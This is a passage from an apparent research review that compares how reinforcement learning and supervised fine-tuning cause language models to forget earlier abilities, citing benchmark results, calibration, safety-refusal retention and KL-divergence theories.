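On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses also produce such changes. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among k options. If its accuracy is a, it gets (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions right by luck. They estimate the forgetting due to chance as

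F_chance = (1 − a_before)/(k − 1) × (1 − a_after)

and subtract it from F.

This correction is too small. Suppose a model knows the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option questions, both before and after training, and guesses the rest. On average, it gets 700 right each time, including 100 by luck. After training, it will get about 75 of the 100 questions it first answered by luck wrong, because it has to guess again. The formula subtracts only 30 questions, because it multiplies the share of lucky guesses (0.1) by the model's error rate on all questions (0.3) instead of its error rate when guessing (0.75). That leaves 45 questions counted as forgotten, although the model forgot nothing. A simple control would be to test the starting model twice and count how many answers change without any training.

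Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 trained models with their starting models on 12 benchmarks. Reasoning training that began from a pretrained model produced large gains in mathematics and logic and little forgetting overall, though there was more forgetting on general knowledge and most on questions about culture. The study's correction tends to overstate forgetting, so the finding of little forgetting is fairly safe. However, the study combines reinforcement learning and SFT in one category, so its results don't show how much each contributed.

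Answer format also caused some of the apparent losses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which was trained with GRPO, seemed to forget material in many categories. When the researchers read its answers, they found that the main problem was that it didn't follow the prompt, for example by producing random text in several languages. Some models fine-tuned on code gave a number when the test required a letter. INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning, showed almost no forgetting and almost no gains, perhaps because training had barely changed it.

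Estimating a success rate for each question is more reliable than comparing single answers. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) tracks pass@1 on individual test prompts throughout a run, which distinguishes temporary drops from losses the model never recovers. Adding replay to GRPO raised the final training reward in all six mathematics and coding settings and preserved more coverage at large k. These results concern the trained domains, but the same method would work for tasks outside them.

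### Guessing instead of saying "I don't know"

A right-or-wrong reward encourages guessing. Suppose that, in a group of eight rollouts, one guesses correctly, three guess incorrectly and four decline to answer. GRPO gives the correct rollout an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others −0.38, so it penalizes declining as much as a wrong answer. If every training problem has an answer, declining never earns a reward.

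*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) tested models on mathematics problems that lacked the information needed to solve them. Standard reinforcement learning could reduce the rate at which models declined to answer by more than 80%. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, the models largely regained the ability to decline, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems. The improvement extended to factual questions. Changing the training problems changed the behaviour, which is good evidence that the reward on answerable problems was part of the cause.

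Comparisons of public models are harder to interpret. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models attempted factual questions and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. The second measure is expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, so zero is perfect. Accuracy and calibration error cover only questions that every model in a comparison group attempted.

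| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.598 |
| Distilled 14B model (SFT) | 102 | 10.5% | 0.692 |
| Reinforcement-learning 14B model | 103 | 10.0% | 0.684 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.591 |
| Distilled 32B model (SFT) | 76 | 17.5% | 0.640 |
| Reinforcement-learning 32B model | 63 | 17.1% | 0.600 |
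| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% | 0.496 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% | 0.317 |

In both Qwen groups, the model trained with SFT already attempts nearly every question, so reinforcement learning isn't necessary to produce this change. The SFT models were also slightly worse calibrated than the reinforcement-learning models. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate and better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3. If both were overconfident throughout, average confidence was about 66% for DeepSeek-R1 and 77% for DeepSeek-V3.

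Format may also affect the first column, because Tu and colleagues counted a question as not attempted whenever they found no answer in the output. The controlled entropy experiments described earlier are better evidence that reinforcement learning can cause overconfidence.

### Recalling facts

A model can decline less often without having forgotten any facts, and some reasoning models recall facts better than their non-reasoning counterparts. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, asked models what various medical codes meant. DeepSeek-V3 answered 54.1% correctly and DeepSeek-R1 77.8%. When the prompt told the models to work through the classification level by level, DeepSeek-V3 reached 71.7% and DeepSeek-R1 79.2%. Much of the original gap therefore came from how the models searched for an answer rather than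 what they had stored. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two models differ in several stages of training.

In a controlled experiment, the team then trained Qwen3-8B-Instruct on obscure facts that it couldn't recall and had probably never seen, and tested it on common facts that it had also failed to recall in three attempts. The two sets covered different kinds of relation, so the training data did not reveal the test answers. The model recalled 10.1% of the common facts after GRPO, compared with about 1% after SFT on the same data. It recalled 9.6% after repeated fine-tuning on its own latest correct answers, so most of the gain doesn't depend on GRPO's negative advantages.

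This experiment isolates the training method, but it can't detect forgetting. The test contained only facts that the model had failed to recall, so the score could only go up. Measuring losses as well as gains would require including facts the model already recalled.

Longer reasoning may interfere with simple recall. Zhang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 to trace two patent codes up to the lowest category they shared. On a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.865 on the shortest paths and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.725. DeepSeek-R1 scored higher when the paths had four or more steps in total. Each path length had only 20 questions, so the exact length at which DeepSeek-R1 starts to do better is uncertain.

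### Following instructions and general benchmarks

Tu and colleagues cite studies in which training for long reasoning made models worse at following instructions. A longer answer gives a model more chances to break a format or violate a constraint, so a fair test has to separate the effect of length from any loss of ability.

Reinforcement learning can also improve instruction following without much damage elsewhere. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, rewarded two fine-tuned models for obeying constraints such as length, keywords and style. Code checked the simple constraints and a reasoning model judged the others. One of the models, the fine-tuned version of *Tulu 3*, improved from 68.4% to 84.5% on IFEval. On seven general benchmarks, the two models' scores fell in only three of 14 comparisons, by at most 1.4 percentage points.

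The comparisons start from the fine-tuned models, so the earlier SFT can't explain the changes. But some gains may come from changes in format. One model's score on the reasoning benchmark BBH rose from 21.5% to 32.2%. The starting score was low for a model that scored 54.3% on the difficult knowledge test MMLU-Pro, so the rise could reflect clearer answers as well as better reasoning. The training also rewarded instruction following directly, so the study doesn't show how training on mathematics would affect that ability.

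*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with rewards for mathematics alone. Its score rose from 58.5% to 82.9% on the coding benchmark HumanEval and from 26.5% to 64.2% on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it stayed at 43.4%. A second run from the same pretrained model, using questions from the web, lowered the GPQA score to 38.9%. Neither run was preceded by SFT, so they isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The lower GPQA score is weak evidence of forgetting, because the percentages fit a test of 198 questions, which would make the difference only nine answers. The large gains on HumanEval and Arena-Hard may come partly from learning to answer in a usable form, which pretrained models often fail to do.

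Small losses also appear in agent training. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on agent environments lowered one model's score on the knowledge test MMLU-Redux from 77.3% to 74.9% and its IFEval score from 71.3% to 69.3%. A stronger model lost 0.3 points on MMLU-Redux and 1.1 on IFEval. SFT led to larger losses for both models on both tests.

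### Safety training

Models that learn to refuse harmful requests could lose this behaviour during later training. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, compared models before and after RLVR on five sets of harmful prompts. On a scale from 0 to 4, average harmfulness changed by −0.019 (95% interval −0.040 to 0.006). They concluded that RLVR preserves safety. In two models trained with SFT, harmfulness rose by an average of 0.83.

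The average hides a difference between starting models. Here are the shares of harmful answers on the largest test set, which had 1,000 prompts:

| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Programming, GRPO | 14.3% | 14.9% |
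| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics, GRPO | 9.9% | 15.7% |

Harmful answers decreased only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered most harmful requests before training and so had little safety behaviour to lose. All three models trained from instruction-tuned versions gave more harmful answers afterwards. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the increase is about four standard errors, too large to dismiss as noise. That model's results on the other four test sets were mixed and changed less. The programming model also looks better on the 0-to-4 scores, where its harmfulness on the largest set fell from 1.45 to 1.20.

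These before-and-after comparisons separate the effect of RLVR from that of the earlier SFT, and every model got the same instruction to think step by step. They suggest that RLVR usually changes safety only slightly, but they don't show that this always holds.

Cho and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. They treat an answer as following one of several possible paths, each with a probability g of earning the reward and a probability s of being safe. With the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β, the average safety on a prompt changes by

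Cov(s, w) / E[w], where w = exp(g/β)

and both the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's paths. If success and safety are unrelated, the covariance is zero and safety stays the same. But this calculation gives each prompt its own policy, so it leaves out interference through shared weights, the most plausible route by which mathematics training would weaken refusals.

Tu and colleagues argue that long visible reasoning can reveal private information and give attackers more to exploit. Longer answers could create these risks even if the model refused requests as often as before.

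### Agents in unfamiliar environments

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as agents with GRPO in one environment at a time and tested them in four others. The environments covered online shopping, search, crafting, household tasks and a simple grid world. Performance in the unfamiliar environments rose by an average of 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger one, but it fell in 12 of the 40 individual comparisons.

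The largest drop was in the 7-billion-parameter model, whose score in WebShop, the shopping environment, fell from 28.6 to 10.3 after training in BabyAI, the grid world. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list. If so, the problem is as much with the interface as with the underlying skill. But the same training raised the 3-billion-parameter model's WebShop score from 15.3 to 28.4, so dependence on the list can't be the whole explanation. The smaller model's score on household tasks fell instead, from 13.2 to 4.5.

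The experiment isolates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of earlier SFT, since every comparison begins with the same instruction-tuned model. It does not show whether the BabyAI-trained model lost planning ability or familiarity with WebShop's commands. Giving the model a list of valid WebShop actions would help to distinguish the two.

Skills learned through reinforcement learning survived further training better. When the 7-billion-parameter model trained in WebShop and then in the crafting environment, its WebShop score fell only from 86.5 to 86.3. Xi and colleagues found little forgetting across 20 such pairs of environments. After training in all five environments one after another, the model performed about as well as one trained on all of them together, although it was more prone to forgetting household and search tasks during the sequence.

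## Why reinforcement learning often forgets less than supervised fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning sometimes harms abilities outside its training task, but supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often harms them more. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods over dozens of runs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. Both methods used the same prompts. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. For SFT, they trained the model to imitate provided answers, which came from DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry.

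Because a model that learns less usually forgets less too, Shenfeld and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and other settings, then compared the best retention each method achieved at a given accuracy on the new task. As that accuracy rose, scores on the old benchmarks stayed nearly flat with GRPO but fell with SFT. The fall was steepest when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a sharp loss. SFT on chemistry showed the same trade-off in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

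### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that a model forgets more the further training moves it from its starting point, as measured by KL(starting‖trained) on prompts from the new task. In their account, reinforcement learning forgets less than supervised fine-tuning because it finds solutions with a smaller KL divergence.

They tested this on a network small enough to train hundreds of times. It first learned to recognize clothing and to label handwritten digits. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd one. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. Many labellings score 100% on the digits, but some are much further from the starting model than others. Suppose the starting model, when shown an even digit, gives each of the five even labels a probability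 of 0.16 and each odd label 0.04.

| New labelling | Accuracy | KL(new‖starting) |
|---|---|---|
| Each even label has probability 0.2 | 100% | 0.22 nats |
| Always "0" | 100% | 1.83 nats |

A reward for correct parity accepts either labelling, but SFT on data that labels every even digit "0" forces the model to use that label. When Shenfeld and colleagues plotted forgetting against KL divergence, the reinforcement-learning and SFT runs fell on one curve, which explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (measured by R²). Measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

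In their strongest test, they found, for each image, the distribution over correct labels that was closest to the starting model's, and drew the SFT labels from it. This "oracle" SFT forgot less than reinforcement learning did. The labels were fixed in advance and involved no reward, so neither on-policy sampling nor a reward is necessary for good retention, at least in this small network.

Shenfeld and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why reinforcement learning should stay close to the starting model. Removing the wrong answers from the starting model's distribution leaves the closest distribution that is always right, as measured by KL(new‖starting). They prove that policy-gradient training reaches this distribution if the available policies form a suitable family and each round of training fits the filtered answers almost perfectly. Neural networks don't generally meet the first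 condition, and GRPO takes small steps instead of completing a fit, so the theorem is only a rough guide.

### On-policy text or negative examples?

GRPO trains on the model's own answers and also learns from its mistakes, and SFT does neither. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these differences by training on chemistry with four methods:

| | Right answers only | Right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
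| Current model's own answers | 1–0 REINFORCE | GRPO |
| Fixed answers from elsewhere | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 REINFORCE gives correct answers an advantage of 1 and wrong answers an advantage of 0, so wrong answers have no effect on training. SimPO trains the model to prefer supplied correct answers over supplied wrong ones. At the same accuracy, the two on-policy methods forgot less and had a smaller KL divergence, while SimPO behaved like SFT. Forgetting on this task therefore depended on the source of the training text rather than on the use of negative examples.

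Shenfeld and colleagues present the result as evidence against *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which they say attributes RL's reduced forgetting to negative examples. The June 2026 version of that paper instead attributes it to selective updates. GRPO makes no update when all the sampled answers to a problem get the same reward, so it doesn't train the model on problems it has mastered or can't yet solve, while SFT keeps pushing the model towards the given answer on those problems too.

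Lai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct on seven image-question tasks in a row, using either SFT or GRPO. By the end, accuracy on a task had fallen from its best level by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the starting model scored 47.5%, the SFT model 30.6% and the GRPO model 48.3%. But SFT used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's, and it learned some tasks better. On questions about medical images, SFT reached 62.2% and GRPO 41.3%.

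Selective updates don't explain the results of the four-method comparison. 1–0 REINFORCE still updates the model when every rollout is right, yet it caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. Lai and colleagues also tried removing problems on which the current model earned no reward. If updates on those problems cause forgetting, removing them should have reduced it, but forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points.

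Removing the KL penalty had little effect on the seven tasks, although training became unstable and needed restarts. The penalty may still have helped on POPE, a separate test of whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image. Without the penalty, the POPE score fell from 86.6% to 74.2% when the model reasoned before answering, but rose when it answered directly. The loss may therefore lie in the model's reasoning rather than its perception of the image.

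### A model with old and new knowledge

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026; not the team behind Bayesian Boundary Gating) also attribute reinforcement learning's lower forgetting to on-policy data. They note that the two training objectives would suggest the opposite result, with SFT keeping more old knowledge. SFT minimizes KL(target ‖ model), which penalizes the model for missing any part of the target distribution, whereas reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(model ‖ target), which lets the model settle on one part of the target and ignore the rest.

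Their answer comes from a simulation in which every possible output is a point on a line. Old knowledge is a bell curve centred at −3 with 75% of the probability, and the new task is a bell curve centred at 3.5 with 25%. If the model is a single bell curve near −3, it can learn the new task only by moving away from the old knowledge. By the time its overlap with the new task has risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old knowledge has fallen by 0.64 under SFT and 0.70 under reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning forgets slightly more, as the usual intuition suggests.

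Because a language model can do many things, Chen and colleagues also tested a simplified model with two bell curves. One, with 75% of the probability, sits at −3.5, close to the old knowledge. The other sits at 0.5 and can move to the new task. SFT now loses 0.12 of the old overlap, while reinforcement learning leaves the old curve largely intact.

SFT causes a loss here because it sees only samples from the new task. Let w be the weight of the movable curve and r the probability that a given sample came from that curve. Training on the sample changes the log-odds of w in proportion to

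r − w

For samples near 3.5, r is almost 1. When w is 0.25, the push is 0.75, and it stays positive until w approaches 1, so SFT keeps taking weight away from the old curve. Reinforcement learning draws samples from both curves. Those from the old curve already fit the target, so training mostly moves the new curve.

However, the simulation favours reinforcement learning. Its target includes the old knowledge, so reinforcement learning is rewarded for remembering, while SFT sees no old examples. If the target contained only the new task, both curves would move towards it and the old curve would not survive. In practice, a reward for solving mathematics problems does not reward remembering anything else. Reinforcement learning also began to forget in the simulation when the movable curve started further from the new task.

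### How fresh the model's own answers have to be

The evidence from language models is more direct. Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown. They then tested the models on the other two tasks, as well as on mathematics and safety. Here are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

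| Training task | SFT, gain / loss elsewhere | REINFORCE, gain / loss | GRPO, gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |

REINFORCE doesn't use GRPO's group comparison, yet it also forgot little, which suggests that the protection against forgetting doesn't come from how GRPO computes advantages. The evidence from Countdown is weak because REINFORCE learned so little on that task, but on MMLU its gain was close to SFT's.

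Removing GRPO's KL penalty also made little difference to forgetting, except for Llama models trained on IFEval, so the penalty is not the main protection against it. This result also weakens the comparison with the simulation, because the penalty is what puts old behaviour into reinforcement learning's target.

Chen and colleagues then asked whether SFT could get the same benefit from the model's own answers. In Self-SFT, the starting model writes five answers to each problem, and SFT trains on the correct ones. By Shenfeld and colleagues' theory, this data is close to the nearest correct solution, so Self-SFT should resemble the oracle. But after training on MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 34.6 points on other tasks with Self-SFT, compared with 0.3 with GRPO. Self-SFT also led to a much larger KL divergence from the starting model (39.3 against 4.1), even though that model had written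 the training data.

Having the model generate new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting to little or none. Training on the model's own answers therefore protected against forgetting only when those answers were regularly replaced. This may be because repeated training on a fixed set keeps making the same answers more likely, while a new set reflects how the model has changed.

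These experiments give the KL law only moderate support. Across models, tasks and methods, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52. GRPO had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, but divergence did not correctly predict which of the two kinds of SFT would cause more forgetting. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on MMLU, Self-SFT had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points, while SFT on another model's answers had a divergence of 9.2 and lost 11.9 points.

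### Training on familiar text

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Preserves Prior Knowledge Better*, looked more closely at the text itself. They cut photographs into nine pieces, shuffled them, and trained Qwen2.5-VL models to recover the original arrangement. The starting models solved none of the puzzles. GRPO could learn because the reward gave partial credit for each piece in the right place, but it needed 27,360 steps. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, in percent. RefCOCO tests locating objects in images, and OCRBench tests reading text.

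| Training | Puzzles solved | RefCOCO | OCRBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 90.0 | 83.4 |
| GRPO | 75 | 89.4 | 83.4 |
| SFT on answers alone | 80 | 32.9 | 51.7 |
| SFT on reasoning by GPT-4o | 78 | 52.5 | 80.5 |
| SFT on reasoning by the GRPO-trained model | 81 | 81.4 | 81.4 |

The last two rows used the same loss, learning rate and batch size, so the difference in training text probably caused the 29-point gap on RefCOCO. The GRPO-trained model's reasoning had lower perplexity under the starting model than GPT-4o's.

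Zhang and colleagues use the gradient product from the earlier account of interference between problems to explain why training on familiar text does less harm. The product is symmetric, so a small training step on text A changes the log-probability of text B by the same amount as a small step on B would change that of A. If learning an old skill made a piece of text more likely, training on that text should tend to support the old skill. This argument is only suggestive, because the symmetry holds for small steps from the same weights, and the model had different weights when it learned the old skills during pretraining.

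Part of the damage from SFT on bare puzzle solutions was to answer format, as the model often answered object-location questions with a list of numbers instead of the required box and label. SFT on text from the GRPO-trained model still lowered the RefCOCO score by 8.6 points, compared with 0.6 for GRPO itself. The remaining gap could come from GRPO's KL penalty, its learning rate, which was a tenth of SFT's, or its use of newly generated answers throughout training.

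### Changes inside the network

*RL's Razor* predicts forgetting but doesn't explain what breaks inside the model. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (May 2026), Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues looked for an explanation in the attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They swapped the activity of individual heads in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct between pairs of chemistry questions, and searched for a small set of heads, which they call a circuit, that was enough to change the answer. The starting model's circuit had 297 of its 576 heads. After two passes of training, the reinforcement-learning model's circuit kept 72.5% of those 297 heads, and the SFT model's kept 59.0%.

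The reinforcement-learning model also kept more of its old abilities, although its KL divergence from the starting model was larger. Rojas Nunez and colleagues conclude that KL divergence alone does not reliably predict forgetting. But they measured the divergence on the old tasks, and Shenfeld and colleagues' law concerns divergence on the new task, so the result doesn't directly contradict the law.

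The circuit evidence is also limited. Circuits that contain about half of all heads overlap a lot by chance. In the study's overall comparison, the SFT circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original circuit's heads, while a random set of the same size would include 46%. The reinforcement-learning circuit had 296 heads and included 68%, compared with 51% by chance. The difference between the methods remains after accounting for chance, but it is correlational and comes from one model. Reinforcement learning also started from the SFT model, so the study tests the effect of adding it after SFT rather than using it in place of SFT.

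### SFT with a lower learning rate

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) argued that much of SFT's forgetting comes from badly chosen settings. Researchers usually pick the settings with the highest score on the new task, but settings with almost the same score may cause very different amounts of forgetting.

For example, Joshi and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use tools. Lowering the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁵ and the batch size from 64 to 16 reduced the tool-use score by 1.03 points, equivalent to one of the test's 97 questions, but raised the average on older abilities by 9.27 points. The model's instruction-following score fell from 73.3% to 40.1% with the higher settings, but only to 69.9% with the lower ones.

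They also repeated four of the comparisons from *Retaining by Doing*. Each cell gives the change on the new task followed by the change on the others, in points:

| Model and new task | SFT, higher settings | SFT, lower settings | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
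| Llama-3.2-1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

In the first row, SFT matched GRPO with essentially no forgetting. GRPO kept some advantage in the other three rows, either learning more or forgetting less, but the lower settings removed most of the damage that had made SFT look much worse than GRPO.

Chen and colleagues had tried a lower learning rate with Self-SFT and found that the model learned less, even after ten passes through the data. Joshi and colleagues may have had more success because they used smaller batches. With 12,000 training problems and two passes, a batch size of 128 gives about 190 updates, while a batch size of 16 gives 1,500. With more updates, the model can change as much as it needs to even though each update is smaller.

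Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found the same effect of the learning rate in a much simpler setting. They pretrained small models on English and then trained them on Spanish until all had reached the same Spanish loss. Lower learning rates preserved more English but needed proportionally more steps. However, a small model trained on so much text that it had little spare capacity could learn Spanish only by losing some English, whatever the settings.

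### Self-distillation and what is left of the on-policy explanation

The main comparison in Joshi and colleagues' study is not with reinforcement learning but with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), an on-policy method that learns from example answers without a reward. The model first writes its own answer to a prompt. A slowly updated copy of the same model, acting as a teacher, sees the prompt together with a correct example. Training then moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at every position of the answer the model wrote, by minimizing

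Σ KL(teacher‖model)

over those positions. Like GRPO, SDFT trains on the model's current text, but its guidance comes from the example.

Joshi and colleagues chose settings for both methods by adding the gain on the new task to the change in older abilities. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the two methods were close on chemistry, where SFT gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 on older abilities, while SDFT gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. They were also close on tool use. SDFT was clearly better on questions from the US bar exam, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Among settings that lost at most three points, the best gain on the bar exam was 18.5 points for SDFT and 7.3 for SFT.

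SDFT worked over a wider range of learning rates, but it also forgot badly when the rate was too high. Training on on-policy text therefore does not guarantee good retention, and a model can retain its earlier abilities without it. *RL's Razor* had already shown this second point with its oracle, but only in a small network and with labels that nobody could compute for a language model. Joshi and colleagues showed it with ordinary SFT data.

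The evidence still supports a weaker form of the on-policy explanation, which is that training on the model's current answers makes forgetting easier to avoid. In the puzzle experiment, SFT on text from a GRPO-trained copy of the model did much less damage than SFT on GPT-4o's text with identical settings. SDFT's wider range of safe settings and GRPO's remaining advantage in three of four comparisons also support this explanation.

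Poor SFT hyperparameters also can't easily explain the original result in *RL's Razor*. Its SFT runs included the learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and the batch size of 16 that worked well for tool use in the later study by Joshi and colleagues, and it compared the best runs of each method. However, the two studies used models of different sizes, and Joshi and colleagues did not repeat that comparison. They also ran GRPO with only one configuration in each experimental setting. A fair test would tune SFT and GRPO equally thoroughly and measure both learning and retention.

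The KL law could hold even if on-policy sampling matters little, because a lower learning rate may reduce forgetting by keeping the model closer to its starting point on the new task. Joshi and colleagues did not report KL divergence, so their results can't confirm this. They found no warning signs of forgetting in the size of the weight changes or in the training loss. The weight-change result agrees with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that weight changes predict forgetting poorly.

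### Little forgetting and a narrower range of answers

A model can stay close to its starting point and still lose some of its range of solutions, because KL divergence gives little weight to rare answers, and pass@k at large k depends on them. Suppose the starting model solves a problem 1% of the time and training reduces this to 0.001%. Pass@256 on that problem falls from 0.92 to 0.003, but KL(starting‖trained), measured only over whether the answer is right or wrong, is just 0.06 nats. The model can lose many such solutions on the training task while its overall behaviour and its performance on unrelated tasks hardly change.

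Small gradient steps can shift a model toward the correct answers it already favored, as Lochab and colleagues' analysis showed. The theorem in *RL's Razor* seems to rule out this kind of narrowing, because the correct solution closest to the starting model keeps all correct answers in their original proportions, but small gradient steps can lead to a different solution. Suppose a problem has two correct answers, which the model initially gives with probabilities 0.30 and 0.03, and training follows the exact average gradient with a separate score for each answer. When 95% of the model's answers are right, the common answer is about 57 times as likely as the rare one, up from 10 times. Even if the model gave only the common answer, it would move just slightly further than necessary, with a KL(trained‖starting) of 1.20 nats, compared with 1.11 for the closest solution that is always right.

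On-policy sampling can therefore reduce forgetting while contributing to narrowing. The model trains on what it already tends to write, which limits how far its behaviour shifts but gives it little training on its rarer solutions. SFT on outside text stayed ahead at large k in Yang's experiment, but unfamiliar text can pull the model further from its old behaviour.

Forgetting old tasks and narrowing on trained ones may also look more separate than they are because researchers measure them differently. Tests of forgetting usually score one answer per question, while narrowing becomes visible only after dozens or hundreds of samples. A model could therefore keep its score on an old programming benchmark but lose some of its rarer solutions. Researchers could check for this by sampling many answers per question on old benchmarks before and after training.
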